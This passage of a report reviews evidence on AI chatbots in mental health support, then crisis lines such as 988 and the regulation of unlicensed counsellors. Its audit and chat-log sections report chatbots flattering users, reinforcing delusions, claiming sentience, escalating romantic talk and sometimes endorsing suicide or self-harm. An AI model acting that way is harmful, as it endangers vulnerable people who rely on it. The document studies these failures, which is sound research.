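Such trials largely leave out the people a safety duty most concerns. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* notes that most chatbot studies focus on mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and that they often exclude people at high risk. Trials of this size can also miss rare but serious harms. ReachMD reports no serious adverse events in the Kai trial, but when none of 336 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9% (roughly 3 divided by 336), or nearly 9,000 people in a million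 users.

### How assistants answer people in distress

In an audit, researchers write or simulate the user's side of a conversation and check whether the assistant's replies are dangerous. This lets them test situations too risky for a trial.

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich et al., 2025) compared how 17 licensed therapists and chatbots available in May 2024, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to the same two scripted scenarios. On average, the therapists asked the person to elaborate 6.6 times and the chatbots 3.4 times. The chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions (7.4 against 3.0) and wrote more than three times as many words. The script stayed the same whatever anyone asked, so the study can't show what the therapists' additional questions would have uncovered.

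In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to support six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals. ChatGPT and Gemini, whose model versions Clark doesn't give, endorsed one each, while the companion chatbots Nomi and Replika endorsed five and three. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month without speaking to any human. Three also supported her wish to join her AI friends "in eternity". The phrase was a euphemism for suicide, no more indirect than Ruth's remark about the autumn, but the chatbots responded to it literally.

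Those results are now mostly out of date, but newer models have not improved steadily. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested three successive OpenAI models with prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. On suicide and self-harm, it found potentially harmful content in 12% of GPT-5's replies, 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's, compared with 0.4% for Ash, a purpose-built mental health chatbot. Ash's task is easier in one respect, because it can refuse questions that a general assistant might reasonably answer for a nurse or a novelist, but that doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse than GPT-5.

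Other tests use longer conversations. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians designed ten simulated users with different levels of suicide risk, some open about it and others guarded. Language models played these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and other models acted as judges. Using models in both roles makes large tests practical, but a simulated user may express distress more clearly than a tired person would.

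The strongest systems do better in the newest results. In *K-Bench* (September 2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental health conversations, the leading models were supportive and consistently assessed several kinds of risk, while weaker ones repeatedly failed to explore risk. This seems to conflict with the test by Peart and colleagues, in which most models did badly when the worrying cues were scattered. The results probably differ because the simulated patients in *K-Bench* were talking about mental health, while Peart's user was doing everyday tasks. An assistant could respond well to an open disclosure and still miss what Ruth says while working on a holiday rota.

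### How harm can build over many turns

Harm that builds over months is harder for an audit to catch than a single bad reply, because each reply may look kind and reasonable on its own.

Suppose Ruth writes in April that her sister sounds tired of her. The assistant has only Ruth's account, and replies that it makes sense to want to give her sister some space. In May Ruth mentions that she has stopped calling, and the assistant praises her for respecting her sister's limits. By June, neither Ruth nor the assistant questions the idea that she is a burden. A therapist might have asked in April what her sister had said.

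Researchers call this tendency to agree and flatter sycophancy. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a comparison in which advice from several language models was more sycophantic than advice from people. Training may be part of the cause, because developers typically tune models on people's reactions to brief exchanges, and an agreeable reply is pleasant even when it is bad advice. Cheng, a researcher quoted by Stanford University (2026), worries that AI makes it too easy to "avoid friction with other people". Her team has found that developers can reduce sycophancy, and that even making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

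Reassurance can cause trouble in a similar way. An anxious person asks whether a racing heart is dangerous, and the assistant replies that it probably isn't. The relief fades, the doubt comes back, and the person asks again because it helped last time. Therapists who treat anxiety often try to break this loop by helping people tolerate the doubt. A friend would probably tire of the tenth question or wonder why the person kept asking, but an assistant will answer it as readily as the first. The boy who told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK may have been caught in this loop, or he may have just needed comfort. Scholich found that chatbots reassured people more often than therapists did, but didn't test whether this made anxiety worse, so the argument that it does rests mainly on clinical theory.

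*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence on dependence. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to make versions whose replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They had 2,028 UK adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

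At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues treat wanting the AI more while liking it less as an early sign of dependence, and 23% of participants showed this pattern. Compared with discussing politics with a cold version, discussing personal matters with a warm one led to one additional case for every 11 people.

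Over a month, the AI's warmth made no measurable difference to participants' emotional or social health. People who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had used the AI only once, so the conversations may have been more unhelpful than harmful. This last comparison was not randomised, and participants used the AI for only a few minutes each weekday, much less than some people do.

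### What happened in delusional episodes

A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. An assistant can strengthen one by treating a speculation as an insight and elaborating on it. The user then comes back with the longer version, which now seems to have independent support, and the assistant elaborates further.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied this process in 391,562 messages from 19 people. They found the participants through a survey on chatbot harm, through journalists, and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. They excluded logs with no sign of delusions. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o and about an eighth were with GPT-5, though the researchers couldn't identify the model nine participants had used.

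The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or to be sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within its next few messages. Conversations ran more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send and elicit them.

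Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

Because the researchers selected people who had been harmed, we can't tell from the logs how often such episodes happen. The researchers also have no comparable logs from people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. If those people received as much flattery, flattery alone would not explain the delusions, and the researchers would have to look for what made these 19 people more vulnerable.

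### What cases and lawsuits can show about cause

A good case report can show whether a belief appeared before or after heavy chatbot use, what the chatbot wrote, and whether the person recovered after stopping. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part. Those cases are enough to take the possibility of harm seriously, but a case report can't show what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot.

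Lawsuits have a different weakness, because a complaint is one side's account and families bring cases only when something terrible has happened. But lawsuits can reveal evidence that researchers rarely get, such as complete conversations and a company's internal test results. A court decides whether the company's conduct contributed to one person's injury, and it might rightly find that it did even if the product lowered risk for most other users. Suicide almost always has several causes, and a message that made things worse one night may be only one of them.

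The trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows how misleading cases can be without a comparison. In the weeks after the conversation, about 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse on brief measures of depression or anxiety. The rate was about the same among people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o and people who had talked about their hobbies. Someone who looked only at the first group could have collected dozens of cases of apparent harm.

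Figures for all users need the same care. According to Stanford University's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, OpenAI has estimated that more than a million people a week show suicidal intent in conversations with its chatbots. This figure measures need, and we can't tell from it whether ChatGPT left those people better or worse off, since many would have been suicidal without it. To find out, researchers would have to compare hospital admissions, suicide attempts and deaths among heavy users with those among similar people who use AI less. They would need usage records from AI companies and outcome records from health services. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities.

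### Compared with what?

For someone who would otherwise have no help, the relevant trials are those that compare chatbots with a waiting list or no intervention. They suggest a modest benefit for depression from purpose-built chatbots, and perhaps a similar one from ChatGPT. Ruth is in this position until the clinic calls. If she then turns the appointment down, the relevant comparison becomes good individual therapy, which neither the Kai trial nor the Chinese one included. Neither comparison fits well for someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend or written in a diary.

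The overall effect depends as much on how many users give up human care as on how well the chatbot works. Suppose a chatbot improves depression scores by 2 points compared with nothing, about what Kai achieved, and human care would improve them by 5, a number invented for this example. Each person who would have had nothing gains 2 points, and each person who gives up human care loses 3. Users are then better off on average only if fewer than 40% of them give up human care. The Gallup figure for people who skipped a provider is only a rough guide to that share, because it covers all kinds of health concerns.

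An average can also hide a few catastrophic outcomes among many small gains. A product that leaves most people slightly better off may still fail someone in danger in a way its maker could have prevented.

"Better than nothing" is therefore a reason to let people keep using assistants, but it doesn't show whether a company has taken enough care. To judge that, it is fairer to compare the assistant with a safer version the company could reasonably have offered. On the suicide and self-harm prompts in *Beyond Simulations*, OpenAI's GPT-5 produced harmful content about a quarter as often as its successor, GPT-5.1. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the changes it made between the two, but some users' lack of alternatives doesn't justify them.

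## What do crisis lines achieve, and what do they owe the people who call?

Crisis lines give free and largely anonymous help to anyone who calls, often from volunteers or staff with no clinical licence. That makes them the closest human precedent for what Ruth's assistant does at night. Their operators have had decades to work out what they owe a caller in danger, and researchers have listened to thousands of calls. The operators also took on this work openly, unlike the makers of general assistants.

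### From the first ring to the follow-up

The main American service is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which took over in July 2022 from a line that had a ten-digit number. More than 200 independent centres answer its calls, texts and online chats. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, funds and oversees the network, and the non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it.

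GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, explains how a call reaches a counsellor. The caller picks a service from a menu, such as help in Spanish or the Veterans Crisis Line. The system then sends the call to a centre near the caller's approximate location, where counsellors are more likely to know the local clinics and mobile crisis teams. If nobody answers within about two minutes, the call goes to a national backup centre. The limit is five minutes for texts and chats. The system still routes texts by the phone's area code, so someone who has moved across the country and kept their number may reach a counsellor who doesn't know what help is nearby. The largest phone companies have until April 2027 to start sending location data with texts.

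988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor assesses their safety more fully. If the person has already harmed themselves that day, the counsellor checks whether an attempt is in progress. A counsellor who spoke to Ruth would have to ask her directly about suicide, and so would not have to guess what her remark about the autumn meant.

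The centre's job continues after the call. Follow-up had been recommended practice since 2012, and 988 Lifeline (2023) made it compulsory. A centre must offer two further conversations to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours, and try at least three times to reach them. The first contact should come within one to three days. In one study of 550 people who received follow-up calls, 79% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. People who agree to such interviews probably valued the calls more than most, and none of them can know what they would have done without the calls.

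### Did 988 reduce suicides?

In April 2026 the medical journal JAMA published a research letter by Vishal Patel and two colleagues on suicides before and after the launch of the 988 Lifeline. They used death records going back to 1999 to forecast how many suicides would have occurred if earlier trends had continued. For people aged 15 to 34, the forecast for July 2022 to December 2024 was 39,901 deaths, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). There were 35,529 deaths, which is 11.0% lower, a difference of 4,372 (95% confidence interval 3,395 to 5,349).

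The researchers then compared states. In the ten where answered calls rose most, monthly calls rose by 146.2% and suicides in this age group were 18.2% below the forecast. In the ten where answered calls rose least, monthly calls rose by 23.6% and suicides were 10.6% below the forecast.

Several other checks fit the idea that 988 helped. Adults aged 65 and over are less likely to use the line, and their suicides were only 4.5% below the forecast. Deaths from cancer, which a crisis line shouldn't affect, did not change significantly. There was no comparable fall in suicides among young people in England, which made no similar change to its crisis services. England had a long-established crisis line, so this comparison concerns the launch of 988, not the value of having a crisis line at all. Leaving the pandemic years out of the forecast made little difference.

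The comparison between states also gives a reason for doubt. If we draw a straight line through the two groups, a state with no rise in calls would still have had about 9% fewer suicides than forecast. This calculation is crude because it uses only two points, but it suggests that something other than extra calls explains much of the fall, or that the forecast was too high. 988 might have helped in ways that call numbers don't measure, for example if its publicity made people more willing to confide in a friend.

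The forecast assumed that a long rise would continue, but the actual suicide rate fell too. Harvard University's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that the rate among people aged 15 to 34 went from nearly 18 per 100,000 in 2022 to about 15. Patel also explained there that the effect had looked slight when the team examined all ages together. Searching age groups after a weak overall result makes a chance finding more likely, but the team had good reason to look at young people because they use 988 most.

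In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who led the survey of adults under 50 described earlier, says that states' use of 988 varies "in ways that are unlikely to be random". A state that promotes 988 heavily may also be spending more on other kinds of prevention. The letter is good evidence that fewer young people died by suicide than earlier trends predicted, and 988 probably contributed, but it doesn't show that the line saved 4,372 lives.

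### What researchers heard when they listened in

Studies of individual calls should give a more direct answer, but most are weak. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Many measured callers' moods at the start and end of a call, with no comparison group. Many also left out the callers in greatest danger, and researchers often lost touch with the callers they did include. One Canadian study had results a week later for only 8.7% of its callers.

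The most robust trial took place in 988's predecessor network, which introduced a suicide intervention course to its centres in stages. Across 1,507 monitored calls, the odds that the caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 1.74 times as high when the counsellor had taken the course as when they hadn't. The trial shows that training improves calls, but it can't show whether calling is better than not calling, because everyone in it had called.

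Brian Mishara and colleagues listened to 1,431 live calls to an American crisis line network in 2003 and 2004, without taking part. Helpers failed to ask about suicidal thoughts in 50.5% of calls and fell below minimum standards in 15.6%, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls, helpers told callers to go ahead and kill themselves. The researchers twice had to start an emergency rescue because the helper had not.

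A later study monitored 241 calls to ten California hotlines in 2014. Counsellors at centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. The network may have raised its members' standards, or better centres may have been more likely to join. Both studies predate 988. SAMHSA now publishes the number of contacts, answer rates, waiting times and the length of conversations, but not how often counsellors ask the required question.

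Researchers have since published more studies, including several of text services, on which Hoffberg and colleagues had found none. In *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) found that phone and text counselling was consistently associated with reductions in suicidal thoughts and distress, but mostly in the short term. The exception was a moderated online peer-support forum in the Netherlands, where about a third of surveyed users felt better afterwards but 12% felt worse.

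Longer-term studies can easily mislead. In Hong Kong, older people who had used a helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of older people in general. People at high risk are the most likely to call, so the higher rate does not mean the helpline harmed them. Comparing suicide rates between heavy chatbot users and other people would raise the same problem.

Studies comparing volunteers with paid staff are useful for judging unlicensed help. In 1,206 calls to centres in Quebec, the two groups had similar results overall, but more experienced helpers seemed to do better. Suicide risk rose during 5.4% of calls taken by helpers with more than 140 hours of experience, and during 12.2% of calls taken by those with less. Some of that difference may arise because people who are bad at the work quit early. Another study, of callers in imminent danger, found that volunteers had more than twice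 the odds of sending emergency services without the caller's cooperation.

### What a centre takes on

A 988 counsellor doesn't need a clinical licence, so the network places most of the obligations on the centre. The obligations cover all six tasks of the safety burden. The table below draws on the safety policy and 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025).

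| Task | What a 988 centre must do |
|---|---|
| Preparing the service | Obtain outside accreditation, and train counsellors before they take conversations alone |
| Spotting danger | Ask about suicide every time, and assess anyone who reports recent suicidal thoughts |
| Responding | Use the least invasive help that can keep the person safe, with a supervisor available at all hours |
| Handing off | Keep a current list of local services, accept and make live transfers, and build formal links with emergency services |
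| Keeping records | Review transcripts, recordings and notes after a complaint or serious incident |
| Paying for harm | Carry liability insurance of at least $1 million per incident and $3 million in total |

The standards also bar centres, even when they are busy, from sending 988 calls to an answering service, letting untrained staff answer them, or making callers press a key on the centre's own automated menu to reach a person. Vibrant can monitor calls silently. A centre in an area that badly needs one can join before it is accredited, but must gain accreditation within a year.

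A centre accepts these duties by signing a contract with Vibrant. This is weaker than licensing in one respect, because no public body can bar a bad counsellor from the work. But the contract covers how the whole service runs, including overnight, which an individual licence doesn't.

Callers don't have to give their name, age or any other identifying detail. Centres may not share identifying information outside 988 without consent, even with the organisations that fund them. The main exception is when a counsellor believes someone's life is in immediate danger.

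The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally shields volunteers at non-profits from personal liability for ordinary carelessness, but not for gross negligence, and it doesn't protect the organisation itself. Washington State goes further by protecting crisis centres as well as their staff when they follow approved procedures and decide in good faith whether to send a crisis team, again except in cases of gross negligence. This is a form of safe harbour, a legal defence or immunity that someone earns by following stated safety practices. The insurance requirement suggests that centres elsewhere still expect to face claims.

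### When the caller refuses help

If someone is about to attempt suicide and won't accept help, the counsellor must first try to agree on a less invasive plan, such as having a relative drive the person to hospital. If that fails, or an attempt is already under way, 988 policy requires the counsellor to request emergency services with or without the person's consent. A supervisor must review every request afterwards, and the centre must confirm that responders reached the person.

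Crisis line counsellors rarely send emergency services to a caller. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) covers nearly two million calls from the 2020 to 2023 financial years, though not all centres reported their figures. Counsellors had emergency services sent in 2.0% of calls. They recorded the dispatch as involuntary in about 0.8% of all calls, or roughly a quarter of those in which they judged the person to be at imminent risk. Practice has varied widely between centres. In a 2007 sample of four centres, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, so what happened to a caller may have depended partly on which centre answered.

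Many more people fear intervention than experience it. In an April 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for ending all intervention without consent. 988 dropped the term "active rescue" when it revised its policy in December 2022, but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the new policy was "not that different" in practice.

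The case for intervening comes partly from the silent-monitoring research. In 33 of the calls from 2003 and 2004, a suicide attempt was in progress, and helpers sent emergency services in only six of them. In response, the network wrote rules for callers at imminent risk. A person in acute crisis may also feel differently a day later, which is a strong reason to keep them alive against their wishes that night. But a rule that saves one caller may deter other people from calling at all, and the poll can't show how many. Researchers could learn more by comparing later deaths among callers to centres that intervene often and centres that rarely do, if they could account for differences in how much danger the callers were in.

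Samaritans, the main crisis line in Britain and Ireland, gives more weight to the caller's choice. Its trained volunteers ask about suicide and will stay on the line with someone who is dying. They will call an ambulance if the person wants one, but under Samaritans' principle of self-determination, they generally won't send help against the wishes of an adult who can still make decisions. The charity makes exceptions, such as for children at risk and people who can no longer decide for themselves.

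In a survey of 1,309 people who had contacted Samaritans, summarised by Spahn and colleagues, respondents reported feeling less suicidal, lonely, afraid and anxious. The survey was online and respondents chose to take part, so it can't show whether respecting a caller's refusal of help leads to more deaths, or to fewer because more people call. If Ruth refused help while in immediate danger, a 988 counsellor might override her, but a Samaritans volunteer usually would not. She ought to know which policy she is agreeing to before she calls, whether she finds the number herself or an assistant gives it to her.

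### What Crisis Text Line did with its conversations

Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose volunteers support people by text message. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared data from these conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had created to sell customer service software. The charity owned part of Loris and had been promised a share of its revenue, and for a time the same person ran both. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that people agreed to its terms of service, which it linked to when they first texted. Within days, it stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete the data already shared.

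Nobody showed that the arrangement had exposed any particular texter. The main objection concerned consent. Someone who is thinking about suicide is unlikely to read a long legal document before asking for help, and even less likely to expect that their conversation will help train software for handling customer complaints. Federal health privacy law probably gave texters little protection, since it mostly covers health insurers, providers that bill electronically, and their contractors, and a free text line is usually none of these.

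These conversations can be worth studying. Two years before the dispute, Hoffberg and colleagues suggested that analysing the language in crisis chats could help counsellors respond better. They warned that such work needed strict rules, because it meant sharing highly sensitive data with technology companies. Crisis Text Line lacked a clear duty to use people's disclosures only in ways they would expect. The 988 rule on sharing might not have filled that gap by itself, because it protects identifying information, which Crisis Text Line said it had removed.

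### Demand, money and a service that disappeared

These duties help callers only if someone answers, and demand is growing. About 19.1 million calls, texts and chats reached 988 centres between July 2022 and September 2025. Over that period, monthly calls rose by 87% and monthly texts by 260%. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that by March 2026 total demand was 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier.

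The network has handled calls better than messages. The share of calls answered rose from about 83% to about 90%, and the average monthly wait never exceeded 39 seconds. Some unanswered callers will have changed their minds and hung up. Average monthly waits for a text reply ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. Texting may suit people who can't face speaking aloud or don't want to be overheard, but in the worst months they waited far longer than callers. A general AI assistant would have answered them in seconds, which helps explain why speed was the most common reason people gave KFF for using AI.

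The need may also be larger than these figures suggest. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey, far more people thought of generative AI as a possible source of support than thought of 988.

Federal grants pay for much of the network, and states also contribute, some through a charge on phone bills. Shastri (2026) reports in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* that the administration requested $534.6 million for 2027 and expected 11 million contacts. That is about $49 in federal money per contact. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that funding falls short of demand in nearly half of US states. Officials in one state told GAO that without federal money they would have to cut their centre's hours and phase out texts and chats. States also use Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to help pay for call centres, and the Georgetown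 Center for Children and Families warns in *In-State Call Answer Rates for 988 Lifeline* that federal Medicaid cuts are adding to the pressure on their budgets.

From September 2022, 988 also offered LGBTQ+ young people a line to specially trained counsellors. The line received 69,571 contacts in June 2025, about 8% of the network's total. The Trump administration ended it on 17 July 2025, and SAMHSA said the service's funding had run out. LGBTQ+ young people could still contact the general line but could no longer choose a counsellor trained for them.

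In February 2026, Congress passed a law that provided $33.1 million for the service and directed the administration to restore it. The service reopened on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Equality Caucus' *CEC Celebrates Return of 988's Specialized Services for LGBTQI+ Youth in Crisis* (2026). The Trevor Project, a charity that helped launch it, has not regained its role, as The Advocate's *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (2026) reports. When the magazine asked what transgender callers could now expect, the health department cited "gender ideology extremism" in its response. A centre's contract sets out what it owes the people who reach it, but it gave these callers no way to demand the service during the more than 14 months it was closed.

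## How do governments regulate people who give mental health support without a licence?

Each 988 centre has a contract that sets out what it owes its callers, but most other unlicensed helpers have no such contract. These include counsellors in private practice, coaches, and peer workers, who draw on their own experience of mental illness. Some governments pay these helpers, some step in only after a complaint, and some do neither. A good deal of unlicensed help works, which makes it difficult to regulate, and any rule for general AI assistants will have to deal with the same difficulty.

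### Lay counsellors in Zimbabwe

The psychiatrist Dixon Chibanda began the Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe in 2006. Lay health workers, some of them known as grandmothers, sit with depressed or anxious people on a bench in a quiet spot outside a clinic. *Evaluating implementation research outcomes for a task-sharing mental health intervention* (Patena, Adenikinju and colleagues, 2025) describes a course of six sessions in which the worker follows a manual and a mental health professional supervises. The worker helps the client choose a problem and plan practical steps to deal with it. Workers talk about *kufungisisa*, Shona for "thinking too much", because the word "depression" carries a stigma. *Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda, Mesu and colleagues, 2011) reports that workers in the pilot received eight days of training.

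The main trial compared 24 whole clinics, picked at random from 42 in Harare (Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues, 2015, *The Friendship Bench programme*). Twelve offered the Friendship Bench and twelve gave an improved version of usual care. *Trained lay health workers reduce common mental disorder symptoms* describes the improved usual care as information and support, an assessment for antidepressants, and referral to a psychiatric facility for anyone who needed it. This is a tougher comparison than the waiting lists in many chatbot trials.

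Six months later, patients at the Friendship Bench clinics scored 4.86 points lower on a local 14-question symptom scale. People needed a score of at least 9 to enter the trial. *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises* reports that the patients also did better on depression, anxiety and disability. Those with suicidal thoughts benefited about as much as the others. This evidence is valuable because chatbot trials often exclude such people, but it covers symptoms, not suicide attempts.

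Patients in the trial attended a median of five sessions, but in ordinary service between 2010 and 2014, only 5.7% of Friendship Bench patients attended four or more. Patena and colleagues also found that workers had trouble following the method outside trials. Even good attendance doesn't guarantee a benefit. In a later trial among people with HIV, listed in *A guide to selecting psychological interventions*, 88.1% attended all six sessions, but after 12 months the programme had improved neither distress nor depression.

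### Peer workers and online communities

The evidence for peer support is weaker. *The effectiveness, implementation, and experiences of peer support approaches for mental health* (Cooper, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) combined 35 reviews and found mixed results. Peer support may ease depression, help people recover and keep some adults with severe mental illness out of hospital. According to *Peer-supported Open Dialogue*, the reviewers thought the results might differ because services run peer support so differently. Services tended to do better when they gave peer workers adequate training, supervision and a supportive workplace. *Developing and testing a community based, online vs. face-to-face peer led intervention* cites a pooled analysis of eight trials of peer groups, with 2,131 participants, which found small gains in hope and other aspects of recovery.

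Nearly everyone recommends supervision, but there is little research on it. *Effectiveness of Peer Support Programs for Severe Mental Illness* (Lee and Yu, 2024), a review of 16 trials with 4,008 participants, found that nobody had yet systematically reviewed peer support supervision.

People can write to online peer communities at any hour, as they can to an AI assistant. Less is known about whether these communities help, and some users of the moderated Dutch forum described earlier felt worse afterwards.

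The Friendship Bench seems to work partly because the worker's role is narrow. The worker deals with common problems, follows a manual for a limited number of sessions, answers to a supervisor and refers serious cases to a clinician. The trial tested these features together, so we can't tell how much each one matters. Patena and colleagues report that the programme is less able to help people with more serious conditions, and that the lack of a reliable mental health system behind it is a barrier.

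### Certification and supervision under US Medicaid

American states can use Medicaid money to pay peer workers. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicaid, set the conditions in a 2007 letter. A mental health professional must supervise the peer worker, the support must fit into the client's wider plan of care, and the worker must complete the training and certification the state requires.

Nearly every state now offers a certificate for peer specialists, according to the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI, 2025). NAMI wants the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to clarify that experienced peers can act as supervisors. CMS left each state to define "mental health professional", and NAMI counts thirty states where that wording, or the state's own definition, creates a problem. The two sides have different ideas of what a supervisor is for. A clinician may recognise psychosis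 sooner, while a senior peer knows what the work demands of someone who has been ill.

These rules have force because a service that ignores them risks losing its Medicaid funding. Because they depend on that funding, they may not apply to peer workers who are unpaid or paid by a charity.

### Australia's power to ban

In most of Australia, people can offer counselling without a government licence, but the government can stop them if they prove dangerous. The National Code of Conduct sets minimum standards for health care workers outside the national registration scheme. These include counsellors and psychotherapists, according to *Code of Conduct FAQs and Resources* from HaDSCO, the complaints office that enforces the code in Western Australia. *Interstate orders*, from the Northern Territory's HCSCC, lists six states and territories that apply the code. Tasmania's Health Complaints Commissioner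 also now invites complaints under it, in *Code of Conduct*.

The code requires workers to practise safely and ethically, keep records and hold insurance. It forbids misleading clients, exploiting them financially or having sexual relationships with them. Workers must also display the code where they practise. PACFA, a professional association for counsellors and psychotherapists, reminds its members in several states of this requirement.

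The code applies to a wide range of people. According to the *Code of Conduct* from South Australia's HCSCC, it covers a provider whose work fits the legal definition of a health service if a reasonable person could claim to be seeking and receiving one. Utah's test for a mental health chatbot is similar, since it also depends on what a reasonable person would believe.

Anyone can complain, including a relative or a colleague. If a worker poses a serious risk to the public, the regulator can restrict or ban their practice while it investigates, and can later make a lasting order. Western Australia's regulator can also start investigating before anybody complains (HaDSCO, 2022). In September 2022, New South Wales gave its complaints commission the power to ban a whole clinic instead of only the offending practitioner, according to a news report quoted in Australian Emergency Law's *Revised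 code of conduct for non registered health practitioners in NSW* (2022).

The scheme often acts too late, because a ban usually follows a complaint and a complaint usually follows harm. A client who feels ashamed, or who still trusts the counsellor, may never complain. *A National Code of Conduct for health care workers*, the final report behind the scheme, recommended a national register of bans and shared data on complaints. Even complete records of both couldn't show how many clients the code had protected, and good evidence on that is lacking.

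### Disclosure and complaints in Minnesota

Minnesota tried several ways to regulate unlicensed therapists before giving up. In 1985 a state task force found that unregulated psychotherapists had committed much of the sexual misconduct it examined, and that lawsuits didn't stop them from practising. Two years later the state set up a board to issue permits. It expected 15,000 people to file for one, but only about 700 did, partly because many of the others qualified for new licences the state introduced at the same time. In 1991 the state created an office to investigate complaints. Minnesota Office of Mental Health Practice (2009), a report to legislators, describes this history.

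The law, now among the repealed sections of Minnesota Statutes, relied heavily on disclosure. Before treatment began, most unlicensed practitioners had to give each client a "bill of rights", and the client had to sign for it. It listed the practitioner's qualifications, fees, approach and any supervisor, and explained how to complain to the state. It also had to say in bold print that Minnesota had no uniform training standards for all mental health practitioners. If Ruth had gone to an unlicensed counsellor there in 2005, she would have known from the first session whom to call about a problem.

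The law also banned sexual contact, seductive talk, misleading advertising and breaches of confidence. The office could act on a careless disregard for a client's safety without proving that anyone had been hurt. It could suspend a practitioner, end their right to practise or impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. It did not have to rely on clients to come forward, because licensed professionals had to report misconduct they knew about and insurers had to report malpractice payments every quarter. Most complaints came from health professionals.

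By early 2009 the office had received more than 1,000 written complaints and taken 100 enforcement actions. Sexual misconduct and other boundary violations were the most common subject. Twenty-eight per cent of the actions restricted, suspended or ended someone's right to practise, while 68% involved a public reprimand or a letter of advice. (Some actions did both.)

That record is hard to judge because nobody knew how many unlicensed practitioners the state had. Annual complaints fell from a peak of 91 in 1995 to an average of 28 in the office's last years. Practitioners might have been behaving better, but there might also have been fewer of them, or fewer people might have heard of the office. Licensing wouldn't necessarily have kept the offenders out. Of 95 practitioners given warnings or more serious reprimands, 20 could have qualified for the state's new counselling licence.

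Minnesota's Office of Mental Health Practice recommended its own closure and a ban on unlicensed practice outside existing exemptions. According to its report, only three states still allowed unlicensed mental health counselling, but the report didn't compare outcomes for clients of licensed and unlicensed practitioners. The law on the office ended on 1 July 2009 (Minnesota Statutes, *Office of Mental Health Practice*, 2009).

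A similar law still covers unlicensed complementary practitioners, such as homeopaths and herbalists. Minnesota Statutes' *Complementary and Alternative Health Care Practices* lists meditation and "mind-body healing practices" but doesn't mention psychotherapy or counselling. It requires practitioners to recommend a licensed provider if the client is reasonably likely to need one, a duty the mental health law had lacked.

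### Colorado's register

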